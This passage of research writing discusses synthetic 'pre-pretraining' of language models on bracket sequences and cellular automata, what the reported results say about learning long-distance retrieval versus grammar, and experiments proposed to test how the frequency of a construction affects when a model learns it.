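Another way to test for a prerequisite is to teach it in advance. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial sequences before it sees any text. Some of these sequences consist of interleaved brackets, such as "( [ ( ] ) )", in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later. Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on them first improves a model's grammar, which would make sense if models need to learn nested structure before syntax.

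In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this on larger models and more text. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on four mixtures of text, making 12 settings. Each model trained on brackets for 500 steps and then on 21 billion tokens of text. They called an improvement stable if its average over the second half of training was larger than its standard deviation across checkpoints.

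The average score on ten general benchmarks improved stably in 10 of the 12 settings, but accuracy on BLiMP did so in only 1. The models also became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage in all 12 settings, and this improvement was stable in 7. A control model trained for the same 500 steps on ordinary text performed much like one without the extra training, so the benefit came from the artificial data.

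The benefit does not appear to depend on nested structure. At 3 billion parameters, training on successive states of a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbors, raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points, compared with 1.3 for brackets. It raised BLiMP accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 0.5 for brackets. The automaton has no nesting, but the model has to find the corresponding cell in an earlier state. Training on removing duplicate tokens from a list, which does not require finding a particular earlier position, lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful tasks teach long-distance retrieval rather than grammar.

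This makes it less likely that a lack of nested structure limits how well models learn grammar. It is weaker evidence about the order of learning, because the averages cover steps 5,000 to 10,000 (roughly 10 billion to 21 billion tokens), and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia learns most of basic agreement within 4 billion tokens. Pre-pretraining could have made agreement emerge sooner in these models without changing their later scores. The BLiMP results were also unstable. In one longer run, the difference from ordinary training fell from +3.0 points at 21 billion tokens to −15.5 at 100 billion.

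### Changing how common a construction is

When Yamaguchi and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in the document mixture from 1.3 to 17 percent, the benefit of pre-pretraining hardly changed. This is only a rough test of frequency, because changing the mixture alters many patterns at once and does not isolate a grammatical construction.

Jian and Manning cite several studies in which models generalize to structures that were missing from their training data. Models could not do this if only a construction's own frequency mattered, so they must also draw on related patterns. Deep linear networks similarly pool evidence from many items. The studies of missing structures measure what a model can eventually do, so they don't establish when it learns to do it.

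A more direct experiment would train copies of one model on versions of the same text that differ, as far as possible, only in how common relative clauses are. GPT-2 small starts to distinguish relative clauses after about step 1,000. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, making them ten times as common should move that point to about step 100, around or slightly before the time the model starts to separate to-dative from motion verbs. If, beyond some frequency, the model stopped learning the distinction any earlier, the limit could come from a prerequisite or from the complexity of relative clauses. Researchers could then look for features that always form just before that point and block them in another run.
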